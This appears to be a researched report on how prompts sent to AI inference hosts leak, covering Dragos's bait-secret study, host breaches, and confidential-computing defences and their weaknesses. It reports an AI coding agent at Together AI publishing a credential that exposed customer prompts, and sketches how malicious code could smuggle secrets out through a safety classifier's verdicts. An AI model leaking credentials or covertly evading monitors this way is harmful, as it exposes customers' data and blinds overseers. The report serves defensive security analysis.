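and with 300 keys it is about 95 percent. If the intruder never tries a key, the chance is zero however many prompts Dragos sends. The findings are therefore a minimum, and a host that raised no alarm isn't necessarily safe. They don't give a breach rate for the industry either, because Dragos tested widely used services and not a random sample of hosts.

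### Intruders inside three hosts

The earliest of the three breaches began in mid-July, and none of the hosts knew about the intruders until Dragos told them. The hosts were processing real customers' requests alongside the bait, so the attackers almost certainly copied both, according to *Dragos planted 2m secrets in AI prompts and caught 3 hacked providers* (Constantin, 2026).

The largest breach involved a couple of hundred AWS keys. Dragos had sent each key in one request to a single host, during a few short windows in late October. The attacker stole every request from those windows, including some that the host had rejected before any model ran. Dragos concludes that the attacker was copying requests at the host's entry point. KBY Technologies rightly calls this an interpretation, not a confirmed cause, but it explains the theft of the rejected requests well, because someone reading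 only the model's cache or the accelerator's memory would not have seen them.

In the other two breaches, some of the stolen requests were marked ZDR.

The thieves tested some keys within hours. They made tens of thousands of requests to AWS, in which they listed storage buckets, searched the services that hold passwords and settings, tried to turn on models in Bedrock, and tried to create users so they could keep their access. Keys sent to two different hosts turned up on one rented server, so the same attacker had probably broken into both. On 1 November this attacker started using ARTEX, an AI-driven penetration-testing tool, but only to confirm that keys they already had still worked.

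The thieves found nothing because the accounts were empty. With a key from the bank's coding agent, they might have found customer records. They also tried to create users, and a new user can keep its access after the company replaces the stolen key. A company that discovers such a theft therefore has to look for unfamiliar users as well as change its keys.

### Sellers who turned on logging

Other readers didn't have to break in, because the prompts were sent to them. On an inference marketplace, independent sellers offer to run models, and the cheapest gets the request. The Hacker News reports that some sellers listed models at the lowest prices, turned on request logging and collected the prompts that arrived. They appeared to be individuals on home internet connections. One of them, using a Mac in France, took passwords from two prompts and typed in administrator logins by hand, then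 tried several planted AWS keys from the same machine.

Dragos had sent one of those keys through a different gateway, which was forwarding some of its traffic to the marketplace. The gateway's customers had no way of knowing this, so a company that avoided the marketplace could still have had its prompts read there. The operator has since told Dragos that the forwarding has stopped.

Cornelißen also passes on a warning from Dragos that some of the cheap capacity on such marketplaces runs on stolen keys. This may be why the intruders tried to turn on models in Bedrock. They could sell inference from somebody else's AWS account and leave the victim to pay for it.

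### Links opened days later

The results for one Chinese AI laboratory are the most direct evidence against a ZDR promise. Between July and October, the laboratory's systems opened the secret links from more than half of the prompts sent to its models. The share was about two-thirds for requests marked ZDR or "no data collection", so the setting gave customers no visible protection.

Prompts sent to American hosts that resold the laboratory's models triggered the same fetching. The bank in the earlier example chose to run DeepSeek-R1 on Bedrock so that its files would never reach DeepSeek. This protection depends on the host running the weights itself. If the host passes requests on to the model developer, a Chinese company can read the customer's prompts even though the customer's contract is with an American company.

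Moore's post doesn't name the laboratory. A week later, The News International's *MiniMax data exposure warning* (2026), citing Reuters, reported that Dragos had identified MiniMax, a Chinese model developer, as the company whose cloud systems had exposed the data of users who had opted out of storage. The details closely match Moore's account, so MiniMax is very probably the unnamed laboratory. Atlas Cloud, another company that had offered MiniMax's models, told users to treat any sensitive information they had sent to MiniMax as exposed.

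송 (2026) reports in *OpenRouter, 미니맥스 프롬프트를 제3자가 읽은 정황에 ZDR 표시 뗐다* that the gateway OpenRouter had by then emailed users of MiniMax models, warning that third parties might have read prompts and outputs and advising users to replace their keys. The test links had been opened 40 to 130 hours after Dragos sent them. That delay is too long for a web tool opening links while the model answered. An automated system that saves links and checks them later, for security or to build a search index, could explain it, but that system would also have to keep part of the prompt.

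It is also unclear who read the prompts. Le Monde Informatique's *MiniMax visé par des soupçons d'exposition de données* (2026) attributes the visits only to unidentified parties. They could have come from the laboratory's own crawler or from an outside company with a copy of the prompts. Moore thinks the laboratory kept the flagged prompts and passed them to other companies. The idea of outside readers has some support, because a program on a different cloud tried to download private code repositories mentioned in the prompts, and did so only for this laboratory's models.

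In another case, someone posted a secret link in a chat on Feishu, a Chinese workplace app, 24 days after Dragos had sent the prompt. Within two minutes, three desktop computers and three phones in Beijing and Shanghai had opened it. Dragos had given the provider only the first eight characters of the link, so whoever posted it must have had a stored copy. It seems quite likely that an employee investigating Dragos's complaint found the full link in the company's records and showed it to colleagues. But even this innocent explanation depends on a record that, under ZDR, should not have existed 24 days later.

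Dragos found a milder case at a large American provider, which was still visiting a secret link more than two months after receiving it in a single request to its search service. A search service has to open links, and its crawler may have kept only the address. Even so, customers who put private links in search requests should expect the provider to revisit them.

### OpenRouter's removals and the hosts' notices

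On 22 November, OpenRouter announced in *Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers* (2026) that it had removed three hosts and withdrawn ZDR status from 125 endpoints (an endpoint is one host's entry point for one model). Some of the 125 belonged to hosts that Dragos had flagged, and OpenRouter withdrew the status from the others as a precaution. It also notified all customers who might be affected. The tests showed no breach of OpenRouter itself.

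A gateway cannot delete anything from a host's disks, so when a customer asks for ZDR, the gateway can only choose a host that has promised not to store the request. Until November, OpenRouter's ZDR label meant roughly that the host had made this promise. The company is now adapting Dragos's method to test hosts continually, and is checking network paths for hosts that forward requests to third parties. A host that lost its ZDR status has to pass validation to get it back. This is an improvement, though the new tests will also miss a host that copies prompts silently.

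OpenRouter still hadn't named the removed hosts on 1 December, according to *Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter* (2026). Dragos hasn't named the three breached ones, and neither company has confirmed that they are the same three. OpenRouter's announcement links to notices from Together AI, Phala and Novita, but a notice doesn't mean that OpenRouter removed the host. Cornelißen summarises the causes they gave:

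| Host | What happened | Requests affected |
|---|---|---|
| Together AI | A coding agent published a credential that opened a store of prompt samples | MiniMax M3, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K2.6, mainly on 24 June and on 4, 8 and 14 July |
| Phala | An intruder took over an inference server that lacked its full protections | DeepSeek V4 Flash through OpenRouter, from 21 October to 8 November |
| Novita | A routing error sent requests on to MiniMax's own service | Some requests for MiniMax's models, with no dates given |

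Novita's error shows how a request to one host can accidentally reach the model developer. Novita acknowledged that third parties might have read or stored the contents.

Together AI told customers in *Security event* (2026) that the leak involved some of the prompts they had sent in June and July. *Together AI Says Its Own Coding Agent Leaked Customer Prompts* (Faisal, 2026) describes how the leak happened. Together had collected prompt samples for software testing, which it says it was authorised to do, and kept them in a private repository on Hugging Face. An AI coding agent working on one of Together's public code projects included a credential for that repository in the published code. An outsider found the credential and downloaded the samples, which contained five of the researchers' decoy credentials. TrustList's *Together AI says a leaked credential exposed stored prompt samples*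 adds that the outsider then tested secrets found in the samples.

The attacker did not need access to the machines that ran the models, because an agent at the host leaked prompts that customers' agents had sent there. Together has since made zero data retention the default for new accounts and tightened its rules for coding agents.

### Fireworks and its customers

Fireworks AI, an inference host with more than 10,000 customers, had two breaches in October, separate from Dragos's findings. Greig (2026), in *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches*, reports that Fireworks discovered the first on 6 October. A financially motivated criminal group had taken account and billing information, along with secrets that give access to other systems. On 23 October, attackers got into a cloud company that hosted Fireworks' research machines, and the next day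 they used that access to reach the machines and take more data, including datasets. Fireworks told customers about the second breach on 9 November.

At least three well-known companies traced their own incidents to Fireworks. *Notion Customer Data Compromised in Fireworks AI Hack* (Arghire, 2026) reports that the attackers read AI chat transcripts from fewer than one percent of workspaces at Notion, which makes software for notes and documents. The attackers couldn't have linked most of the transcripts to a particular workspace.

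Uber had built a cloud environment for Fireworks to use. An attacker entered it with Fireworks' valid credentials and read drivers' licence details (David, 2026, *Fireworks AI Breach*). Uber's alerts never went off, perhaps because the login looked like normal Fireworks activity. By mid-November, Uber had reported nearly 7,900 affected people in filings with US states (Stan, 2026, *Uber driver licence data stolen via Fireworks AI*).

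The theft from Cursor, the coding tool, also opened a possible route into the computers of programmers who might never have heard of Fireworks. Cursor had given Fireworks, the model host, a key to a storage bucket that held traces, which are step-by-step records of what coding agents did. Like an agent's prompts, the traces contained working credentials that nobody had removed. Those credentials led to a tampered version of the Claude Code extension in the cache of Cursor's extension marketplace.

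A ZDR agreement covers the prompts a customer sends for inference, but not a bucket of traces or a cloud environment that the customer has opened to the host for other work. David therefore advises companies to restrict every key they give a vendor and to practise revoking a vendor's access quickly.

### Why ZDR fails against an intruder

According to Moore, "A privacy flag doesn't help when the attacker is already inside." ZDR takes effect only after the host has answered, and an intruder at the entry point copies each request as soon as the host has decrypted it. The host later deletes its own copy as promised, but the intruder still has theirs.

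So a theft of ZDR requests doesn't prove that the host broke its promise. Nanos, Cloutier and colleagues (2026) write in *Cybersecurity Monday* that the study shows "a bunch of providers aren't actually doing ZDR". That is fair to say of the Chinese laboratory, but the hosts with intruders may have deleted everything on time.

ZDR still limits how much an intruder can take. Suppose a host normally keeps prompts for 30 days and an intruder has access for one day. The intruder could take 31 days of prompts without ZDR, but only one day's worth with it. The advantage shrinks proportionally the longer the intruder stays. Over four months, an intruder could take five months of prompts without ZDR and four with it. ZDR is most valuable against theft from storage, as at Together, where the stolen samples could not have included a request the host had never saved.

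The promise also covers only the company that made it. If a gateway passes a request to a host, which passes it to a reseller, the text is only as safe as the least careful of the three keeps it. Dragos recommends that customers check whether turning on a privacy setting changes where their requests go.

### Thirty-five chances to reach the wrong host

An agent makes this risk worse because, as in the example at the start, it may send the same database password in 35 requests. Suppose a gateway picks a host afresh for each request, with an independent 2 percent chance each time that the host is compromised. The chance that at least one request exposes the password is

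1 − 0.98³⁵ ≈ 51 percent.

The 2 percent is an assumption, since nobody knows the real figure. But even a small risk per request can add up to roughly 50 percent over one ordinary task.

If the customer instead uses one host for the whole task, and that host has the same 2 percent chance of being compromised, the password has a 2 percent chance of being stolen. The average number of stolen requests is the same either way, 35 × 0.02 = 0.7, but with one host, usually none are stolen and occasionally all 35 are. This is much safer for the customer, because a thief needs only one stolen request to get the password.

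If the bank runs 100 such tasks, each with a different password, it will lose an average of about 51 passwords with random routing and two with a fixed host. But with a fixed host, the bank has a 98 percent chance of losing none and a 2 percent chance of losing all 100.

Real gateways fall somewhere in between. A gateway may reuse the same few hosts, and may keep a conversation on one host to use prompt caching. The risk depends mostly on how many different companies see the password. If the 35 requests went to only five hosts, each with an independent 2 percent chance of being compromised, the risk would be 1 − 0.98⁵, or about 10 percent.

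To keep requests on one host, the customer names it in the gateway's settings and turns off automatic switching to another host when the first is busy. This lowers the risk, but the agent will sometimes have to wait or will fail. Dragos also recommends avoiding reseller marketplaces and, where possible, buying directly from the model's provider, which removes the gateway from the path. None of this helps if the chosen host forwards requests, as Novita did by mistake.

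The customer can also make a stolen password less useful by having it expire quickly. A credential that expired after 15 minutes would have been useless to the intruders in Dragos's study who waited several hours to try one, but it would not have stopped the operator in hrbrmstr's trap, who needed only ten seconds.

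## Private inference: hardware that keeps the host from reading prompts

In the largest breach Dragos found, an intruder copied requests at the host's entry point, where the text was readable. Under private inference, the same intruder would have copied only encrypted text. The customer's software checks which code a machine is running, then encrypts each prompt so that only that machine can decrypt it. The host's other systems forward the prompt without being able to read it. The machine processes the prompt in a trusted execution environment (TEE), a protected area whose memory the machine's owner and operating system cannot read.

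### Two disputes in September 2026

Breaches are one reason to want this. Another is distrust of the model developers themselves, which became public in September 2026.

According to Reuters' *Palantir, Nvidia curb AI model use over data fears, The Information reports* (2026), Nvidia limited Anthropic's models to less sensitive tasks and used its own Nemotron models for internal work. Booz Allen Hamilton, a US government contractor, barred employees from using Anthropic's commercial model for proprietary cybersecurity work. Palantir, which sells data-analysis software, wanted an irrevocable guarantee of zero data retention from Anthropic before offering the models to its customers. The report, which relied on unnamed sources, also mentioned earlier complaints about Anthropic's 30-day retention rule for Fable. None of these companies immediately answered Reuters. Anthropic and OpenAI say they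 don't train on customers' data unless a company opts in, though they do collect anonymised metadata.

On 8 September, OpenAI published an AI-generated, computer-checked proof that resolved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the motion of fluids. Willison (2026), in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, relays a complaint from Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University. Buckmaster had spent almost a year on related problems with Levent Alpöge, who works for Anthropic, and the two had put all their drafts into OpenAI's Codex. He asked OpenAI whether its model had trained on those sessions or had access to them. OpenAI answered that the model did not look up user data. He asked again about training and, by this account, received no answer.

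Mills (2026), in *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy*, reports that OpenAI denied any ties to other research. Popular AI (2026), in *OpenAI says AI solved a $1 million math problem*, adds that OpenAI said neither its researchers nor its agents had accessed the two mathematicians' data. OpenAI's first account did not rule out that de-identified data from the mathematicians' use of its products had helped improve its models, though Buckmaster acknowledges having no evidence that this happened. OpenAI may train on data from personal ChatGPT and Codex accounts unless the user opts out, but by default it does not train on data from business products or the API.

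Neither dispute produced evidence of misuse, but the customers could not check because only the developers could see what their systems had done with the text. Interest in confidential computing, the general name for processing data inside TEEs, was already growing. Forough and colleagues cite a 2025 survey of more than 600 IT leaders in which 18 percent had it in production and 57 percent were testing it.

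### From a protected machine to an encrypted reply

Most designs follow roughly the same sequence. The client here is the customer's agent program or a small library it uses to send requests.

1. The host starts a virtual machine on a processor with a protected mode, such as Intel's TDX or AMD's SEV-SNP. The processor encrypts the virtual machine's memory with keys that it never reveals to software. The host can switch the virtual machine off but cannot read its memory.
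2. The GPU, the accelerator that will run the model, starts in confidential mode. It and the processor verify each other, agree on a key and encrypt whatever passes between them. Debugging features that could copy out the memory stay off.
3. While the virtual machine starts, the hardware computes a fingerprint of the firmware, the operating system and the serving code.
4. The virtual machine generates a pair of keys. Anyone may use the public key to encrypt a message, but only the private key can decrypt it, and that never leaves the protected memory.
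5. The hardware signs an attestation, which contains the fingerprint and the public key.
6. The client checks the signature against the chip manufacturer's certificates and compares the fingerprint with a published list. If either check fails, it sends nothing.
7. The client uses the public key to set up a session key with the virtual machine, and encrypts the prompt with it. Gateways and load balancers pass the result along without being able to read it.
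8. The virtual machine decrypts the prompt, runs the model on the GPU and encrypts the reply with the session key.

The fingerprint in step 3 comes from a chain of calculations. The hardware keeps one short value, *m*, and updates it for each component it loads:

*m*(new) = H( *m*(old) ‖ H(component) )

H is a hash function, which turns a file of any size into a short number that is, for practical purposes, unique to it. The sign ‖ means "followed by". The final value depends on every component and the order in which they loaded. If someone at the host adds code that copies prompts to a disk, the value changes, and there is no known way to restore the old value by loading another component.

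The signed statement includes the public key, as in step 5, because otherwise a dishonest host could run the approved code on one machine, show the bank that machine's genuine attestation, and supply a different machine's key. The bank would then encrypt its files for the wrong computer. The client should also send a random number for the hardware to include in the statement, so that the host can't reuse an old statement.

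When Stanford researchers tried private inference between a laptop and an H100 in 2025, they had to write the protocol themselves because no ready-made code existed (Hazy Research, *Mind the Trust Gap*, 2025). It is easier now because Google Cloud offers kits for both the client and the server, and *OpenPcc* is an open-source prototype that checks the processor and the GPU together.

### What outsiders need to see

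Attestation identifies the code but doesn't show that it is harmless. To judge that, every party whose data is at stake needs access to the source code, according to Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025). If only the host and the model developer can see it, they can protect themselves from each other, but the customer still has to trust both. Making the code public lets the customer inspect it too.

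Even when the source is published, the program on the server might not match it, because whoever compiles the program could add a function that leaks prompts. The best remedy is a reproducible build, in which anyone who compiles the same source gets the same program, down to the last bit. An outsider can then compile the source, compute the program's fingerprint and compare it with the one in the attestation. Every stage has to be reproducible, including the packaging of the finished system. If that isn't possible, specialists can use analysis tools to compare the program with its source, but this is slower and less certain.

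Attackers can also compromise a protected program through its build tools or borrowed components. Pattern Labs and Anthropic cite a 2016 conference talk about developers who used an unencrypted connection to download tools for building protected programs. An attacker on the network could have altered the tools and, through them, every program they were used to build. Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend removing every component that the protected program doesn't need.

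Finally, the list of approved fingerprints should be public and permanent. Otherwise a host could approve a special build for a single customer, perhaps under a court order, and that customer's client would accept it. A public log that nobody can edit undetected would expose the extra build. Few customers will compile the serving code themselves to check its fingerprint, but they benefit if some outsiders do and would publish a mismatch.

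### Four designs

Apple's Private Cloud Compute, introduced in June 2024, became the model for later systems. It handles AI requests that are too demanding for an iPhone or a Mac. The servers use Apple's own chips and have no remote login for administrators. Apple publishes the software image of every production build in a public log, and its devices send data only to servers whose software is in that log. A relay run by another company hides the user's network address from Apple. Researchers can run the published images on a Mac. Apple has also released the source code of some security components and offered up to $1 million for reports of serious flaws.

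Every device runs the check automatically, which is an advantage over designs that rely on customers to do it themselves. But Apple makes the chips, writes the software and runs the service, so users have to trust its hardware completely. *Private AI clouds are the future of inference* notes that Google and Meta also have such systems in production, and that their users still have to trust the hardware's manufacturer, the operators of the network relays and the systems that monitor for abuse.

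Anthropic has described a design in which the protected part is a small program called a loader, which decrypts data, passes it to the accelerator and encrypts the results. The rest of the inference server is outside the protected part and can change often without affecting the protection. The loader runs only programs signed by an internal build server, which confirms that several engineers have reviewed the code. A separate keyserver checks the loader's attestation and releases the decryption keys only if the attestation passes.

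This design would make it much harder for an intruder to steal Claude's weights, which is one of its two purposes. It gives customers less protection, because another Anthropic server still decrypts each request before the loader receives it, and Anthropic would normally run the keyserver that determines what is trusted. Anthropic is considering arrangements in which outside parties examine the code and run their own keyservers. That would be a substantial improvement, because Anthropic could no longer approve new code by itself.

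OpenAI announced Private Inference on 29 September 2026 and began testing it with a small group of business customers on 25 November. *OpenAI Starts Testing Private Inference* (Faisal, 2026) reports that prompts and responses stay encrypted except inside attested hardware, and that outsiders can verify the hardware's security. OpenAI is still adding the necessary machines and has given no date for general release. *OpenAI测试私密推理功能* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, adds that OpenAI hasn't announced a price. Neither report mentions published serving code. A bank invited to join the tests should first ask whether OpenAI will publish that code. Without it, attestation would confirm only that OpenAI is running the program OpenAI approved.

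Cohere, a Canadian model developer, is further along. On 16 September it added an encrypted version of Model Vault, its service that gives each customer a separate copy of a model. According to Cohere's *Confidential Computing Primer*, the client encrypts requests directly for the TEE and refuses the connection if the environment is running unexpected code. Intel's attestation service checks the evidence, so Cohere isn't the only one checking its own machines. The separate copies also stop malicious serving code from passing one customer's secrets to another, as in the DeepSeek example.

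*Cohere's Model Vault now encrypts AI inference* (Kerner, 2026) quotes Cohere's Manoj Govindassamy as saying that neither Cohere nor the cloud provider can see customer data, and that each reply comes with an attestation report. Kerner found it unclear whether verification happens on every request or only when the machine starts. Cohere plans to publish the full serving stack so that auditors can confirm it doesn't log or export data. Until then, customers can verify that Cohere hasn't changed the program, but they have to trust Cohere's account of what it does.

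| Design | Status in early December 2026 | Who can check the machine | Serving code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apple's Private Cloud Compute | In use since 2024, for Apple devices | The user's device, automatically | Every build published; source code for some components |
| Anthropic's trusted virtual machines | Research design | Anthropic's keyserver | Reviewed inside Anthropic |
| OpenAI's Private Inference | Customer tests | Outsiders, according to OpenAI | No publication reported |
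| Cohere's encrypted Model Vault | On sale | The customer's client, using Intel's service | Publication planned |

Outsiders can check Apple's design more easily than the other three, but a bank can't buy it for a coding agent. For now, a company that wants private inference with one of the strongest models has to be admitted to OpenAI's tests.

### Catching misuse that the host cannot read

If a host can't read prompts, its staff can't check them for hacking or weapons research. But the host can put a classifier inside the TEE, next to the model. The classifier reads the decrypted text, and only its result leaves the TEE. Anthropic has suggested a stricter version, in which the loader would run the model only if a safety classifier had signed the request.

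Checking each request separately would miss an attack spread over many requests. OpenAI's Private Safety Processing is meant to catch such attacks, and OpenAI was testing it with early customers in August, according to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026). OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) describes how it works. The conversations stay on infrastructure that the customer controls, or on OpenAI's servers under the customer's keys. Automated systems compare related conversations and send OpenAI only the category and severity of what they find. The customer receives the full alert and can show OpenAI the text to appeal. Even under zero data retention, OpenAI keeps images that may show child sexual abuse so that people can review them.

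In the talk *Improving Safety with Privacy*, OpenAI engineer Tetali argues that tools such as attestation can support strong safeguards as well as privacy. That seems right for clear-cut cases, but it is harder to see how it works for borderline ones. A security firm testing its client's network looks much like an intruder, and OpenAI's staff would have to decide whether to suspend it using only a category and a number. An honest customer can send the conversation to prove its case, but a dishonest one will decline, so OpenAI may have to treat a refusal as grounds for suspension.

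The classifier's verdicts can also be used to get around the protection. With 16 categories and four levels of severity, each verdict carries six bits, so malicious code could encode a secret in a series of them. A 40-character key of 320 bits would take 54 verdicts, fewer than the number of requests in an average coding session. In OpenAI's design, the customer would probably notice 54 strange alerts. It would be harder to notice if someone retrained the classifier to flag conversations about a planned merger, because a single verdict would then give the host valuable information.

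To rule this out, the attestation has to cover the classifier's weights as well as its code. Publishing those weights would let criminals test wording against the classifier until they found some that passed. A reasonable compromise would be to publish only a fingerprint of the weights and let an independent auditor test the classifier.

### What the protection costs in speed

In July, Wang, Waqas and Smith (2026) measured how this protection affects performance in *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX*. They rented a Google Cloud machine with one H100 and ran two open models on it, with protection off and on. Mistral-7B has 7 billion parameters, and Qwen3-30B-A3B has 30 billion but uses only about 3 billion of them for each token. In one test, requests arrived at a fixed rate of ten a second for Mistral and five for Qwen. In the other, they kept a set number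 of requests in progress, starting a new one whenever one finished.

| Measurement | Mistral, off | Mistral, on | Qwen, off | Qwen, on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens per second, all requests together | 1,459 | 1,239 | 994 | 820 |
| Tokens per second, each request | 28.5 | 25.2 | 50.2 | 43.9 |
| Average wait for the first token | 280 s | 341 s | 395 s | 504 s |
| Requests finished per second in the second test, at the heaviest load | 1.54 | 1.32 | 1.01 | 0.84 |

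Requests waited several minutes mainly because they arrived faster than the GPU could process them, and encryption contributed little. For Mistral, ten requests arrived each second and the GPU could finish about one and a half. A slower server builds a longer queue, so the wait grew by 22 percent for Mistral and 28 percent for Qwen. Subtracting the wait from the total time gives the time each reply took once it had started, which rose from 35.2 to 40.4 seconds for Mistral and from 19.9 to 22.8 seconds for Qwen, or about 15 percent in both cases. That increase is a better estimate of the slowdown a user would notice on a server with enough capacity.

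In tests by Wang and colleagues, protection reduced total throughput by 15.0 percent for Mistral and 17.5 percent for Qwen. They report the drops as 17.7 and 21.1 percent because they divided the difference by the protected throughput rather than the unprotected one. Their percentages are useful for estimating how much extra hardware a host needs. To replace 100 unprotected GPUs, it would need about 118 protected ones for Mistral, or 121 for Qwen. Qwen also reached its limit at around 32 simultaneous requests with protection, compared with 40 without.

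These results cover one GPU and two fairly small models. The largest models run on many GPUs, and protecting the connections between them adds overhead that the test didn't measure. The researchers also left Secure Boot off, though a real service would probably want this safeguard against tampering with the startup software. The software for attestation and encrypted sessions adds a little more overhead, which in *OpenPcc* was a single-digit percentage of the GPU's computation time.

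Even so, buying about a fifth more hardware costs little compared with a serious leak. For now, Cohere charges the same for Model Vault with or without the protection. The H100 results are a reason to doubt Google Cloud's claim of "minimal performance impact" for its newer confidential machines, though those use a different GPU and may do better.

### Memory taps, bugs and metadata

In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix published an attack called TEE.fail. They built a device from parts costing less than $1,000 and placed it between a server's memory module and its socket to record all the data passing through.

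The recordings were encrypted, but Intel's and AMD's processors produced the same encrypted output whenever the same data went to the same memory address. The researchers worked out a processor's secret attestation key by watching for repetitions while the processor was signing. With that key, they could make an unprotected machine produce attestations that passed as genuine. They also made work appear to be running on a confidential NVIDIA GPU when it was not. A client that performed every check in the sequence above would have been fooled.

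Intel and AMD replied that their products aren't designed to resist physical attacks, and AMD said it planned no fix. NVIDIA replied that physical controls in data centres reduce the risk. These replies describe the products fairly, but private inference is supposed to protect customers from the host, which has the server in its own building. TEE.fail shows that Cohere's primer overstates the protection when it says memory dumps and similar attacks yield "nothing useful" because data outside the processor is always encrypted. The same primer does list physical attacks among the remaining risks.

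The attack requires someone to open the server and control its operating system, so a remote intruder or an employee without access to the machine room can't carry it out. A large cloud company would risk its whole business by attempting it. The danger is greater with a little-known small host, or with one on an inference marketplace whose servers could be in someone's home. A stolen attestation key also works anywhere until the manufacturer revokes it, so one dishonest owner could supply keys to many fake servers. Customers therefore still need to know who physically controls the machine, which attestation alone does not establish.

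*SpliTEE* (Batan Arachchige, Carpentier and colleagues, 2026) points out that NVIDIA has published few specifications for its GPUs' confidential mode, so outsiders find it hard to analyse. Some of its sources report that the GPU's memory isn't encrypted, unlike the processor's.

Bugs in the approved code are probably a more common danger than memory taps. The hardware fingerprints the code when it loads, so if an attacker later takes control of the serving code by sending a request that exploits a flaw, the fingerprint stays the same and clients keep trusting the machine. An ordinary mistake can be just as harmful. A programmer might add a line that writes failed requests to an error log outside the TEE, and the attestation would correctly identify the version containing that line. NEAR AI and Phala, two hosts that use protected hardware, have both had breaches.

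The hardware also leaves metadata visible to the host. The host knows which customer sent a request, when, and roughly how long the prompt and reply were, partly because it needs this information for billing. It could tell from an agent's traffic that a bank's legal department, normally quiet, had made 3,000 requests on a Sunday night. A relay like Apple's can hide who sent a request, but a business customer normally has to log in to an account, which identifies it.

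A TEE protects only the data inside it. Forough and colleagues stress that an agent's tools and stored memories are often outside it, so a web search run from the host still sends out a readable query.

### Proofs and encrypted computation

Reading the serving code takes a lot of work, and a reviewer can miss a bug. In December 2026 the computer scientist Daniel Kang described the stronger aim of formally verifying that serving code does not retain data. A formal proof covers every possible prompt, not only the ones somebody tested.

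One strict way to state such a property is to compare what the server holds after answering two different prompts, *p* and *q*:

state after *p* = state after *q*, for every *p* and *q*

If this is true, nothing about a prompt remains in the server once it has answered. That would rule out forgotten log files and leftover copies in memory, but also some things that customers want. The server couldn't record the number of tokens for the bill unless the proof made an exception. It also couldn't keep a prompt cache. With cached text at a tenth of the normal price, the input for the median call that Zhu and colleagues recorded costs as much as 12,775 full-price tokens (119,000 ÷ 10 + 875). Without a cache, it costs as much as 119,875, more than nine times as much. A practical version would probably let the server keep the text until the session ended and require a proof that it then deleted everything.

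Code could satisfy the equation above and still send a copy of each prompt to another machine while answering, unless the proof about retention also covers outgoing messages. The proof also applies only to the verified code, so it doesn't stop an operator from reading the server's memory from outside. Verified code therefore needs a TEE to keep the operator out, and attestation to show that the server is running the verified version. Together they would be much better than today's ZDR.

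The remaining weakness is the need to trust a chip. Batan Arachchige and colleagues reduce it slightly by keeping the readable text away from the GPU. Most of a model's work consists of multiplying numbers *x*, which represent the text, by a table of weights *W*. In their system the protected processor adds random noise *r* before handing the numbers to an ordinary GPU, and removes its effect afterwards:

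*W*(*x* + *r*) − *Wr* = *Wx*

The processor can compute *Wr* in advance, leaving the heavy computation to the GPU. Without the noise, the researchers could reconstruct prompts from the GPU's data with almost 80 percent accuracy. With it, they learned no more than they could have guessed from an unrelated prompt. The method was nearly twice as fast as running everything on the protected processor, but they tested it only on models with 3 and 4 billion parameters. It also depends on Intel's hardware, which TEE.fail can defeat.

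Fully homomorphic encryption lets the host compute on encrypted numbers without a trusted chip, so even tapping the memory would reveal nothing readable. The subtraction above works because multiplication by fixed weights is simple, but a model also has more complex steps, such as deciding which earlier words matter most, that are much harder to carry out on encrypted numbers. Each operation also adds a little error, and the host has to run a slow refresh to clear it before it builds up and corrupts the answer.

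Encrypted inference is quickly getting faster. Kanpak and Unat needed 544 seconds per token to run GPT-2 small. Bel-0, a system from the encrypted-computing hardware company Belfort, runs a model about 65 times larger, with 8 billion parameters, at two tokens per second. At that speed, a 214-token reply takes 107 seconds, which a patient user might accept.

Reading the prompt is the bigger obstacle for an agent. You et al. reported a best speed of 128 encrypted tokens in 25.3 seconds. At that speed, reading a 119,000-token conversation would take six and a half hours, even if the time grew only in proportion to the length. If the host could keep an encrypted cache and process only the 875 new tokens, each step would take just under three minutes plus the time for the reply, and an 80-step task would take about six hours.

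For now, protected hardware is much faster than cryptographic methods. In the H100 test, one protected GPU produced 1,239 tokens per second with a model of similar size, about 600 times Bel-0's rate. The two systems use different hardware and the comparison is rough, but the result falls within Forough and colleagues' estimate that cryptographic methods slow inference by 100 to 10,000 times. MIRI's *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* gives a similar estimate for a related technique that proves an answer came from a particular model.

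Encrypted computation would also make misuse harder to catch. The host could run a classifier on the encrypted prompt, but the result would be encrypted too, and only the customer could read it. A developer worried about attackers using its strongest model may therefore prefer a TEE even when encrypted computation is fast enough.

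## NEAR AI and Phala: breaches at hosts that used protected hardware

NEAR AI and Phala run open-weight models inside TEEs and sell this as private inference. Intruders breached both companies in the autumn of 2026. At NEAR AI, the attacker used the serving code to get inside the hardware protection while it was on. At Phala, the attacker reached a server where the protection was not in effect. Later, in November, a researcher reported a weakness in the encryption at Venice, which resells private inference.

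### An administrative route without a password

In this kind of service, two programs inside the TEE handle each prompt. A proxy decrypts the request and passes it to the serving code, which at NEAR AI was SGLang. SGLang also has administrative routes, which are addresses that accept commands about the server itself. One lets the operator load new weights into a running model. SGLang can execute code contained in the data sent to this route, so anyone who can use the route can run a program on the server, much as a malicious pickle file can.

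Miller (2026), in *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference*, traces the attack to two mistakes at NEAR AI:

1. The weight-loading route is meant to sit behind an administrator's password. NEAR AI's configuration files never set one, so SGLang obeyed any program that could reach it.
2. NEAR AI had written its own proxy, which should have kept outside requests away from the administrative routes. A bug in the proxy let one through.

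Between 6 and 8 November, an attacker got a request past the faulty proxy to SGLang, which had no password set, and ran malicious code inside the TEE. Fixing either mistake would probably have stopped the attack, because SGLang would have rejected the request if it had required a password, and a sound proxy would have blocked it.

NEAR AI's *Security Incident Report* (2026), published on 9 November, attributes the breach to a vulnerability in SGLang and mentions neither the missing password nor the proxy. NEAR AI was right to report the flaw to the SGLang project, since a route that turns incoming data into code is dangerous, but the incident report makes the breach look more like a supplier's fault than it was. It also gives other hosts little information they can use. The Hacker News' *SGLang RCE Exploit Breaches NEAR AI* (2026) notes that NEAR AI did not give the flaw's number in the public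 register of vulnerabilities, name the affected versions or say whether SGLang had released a fix.

### What the attacker could see

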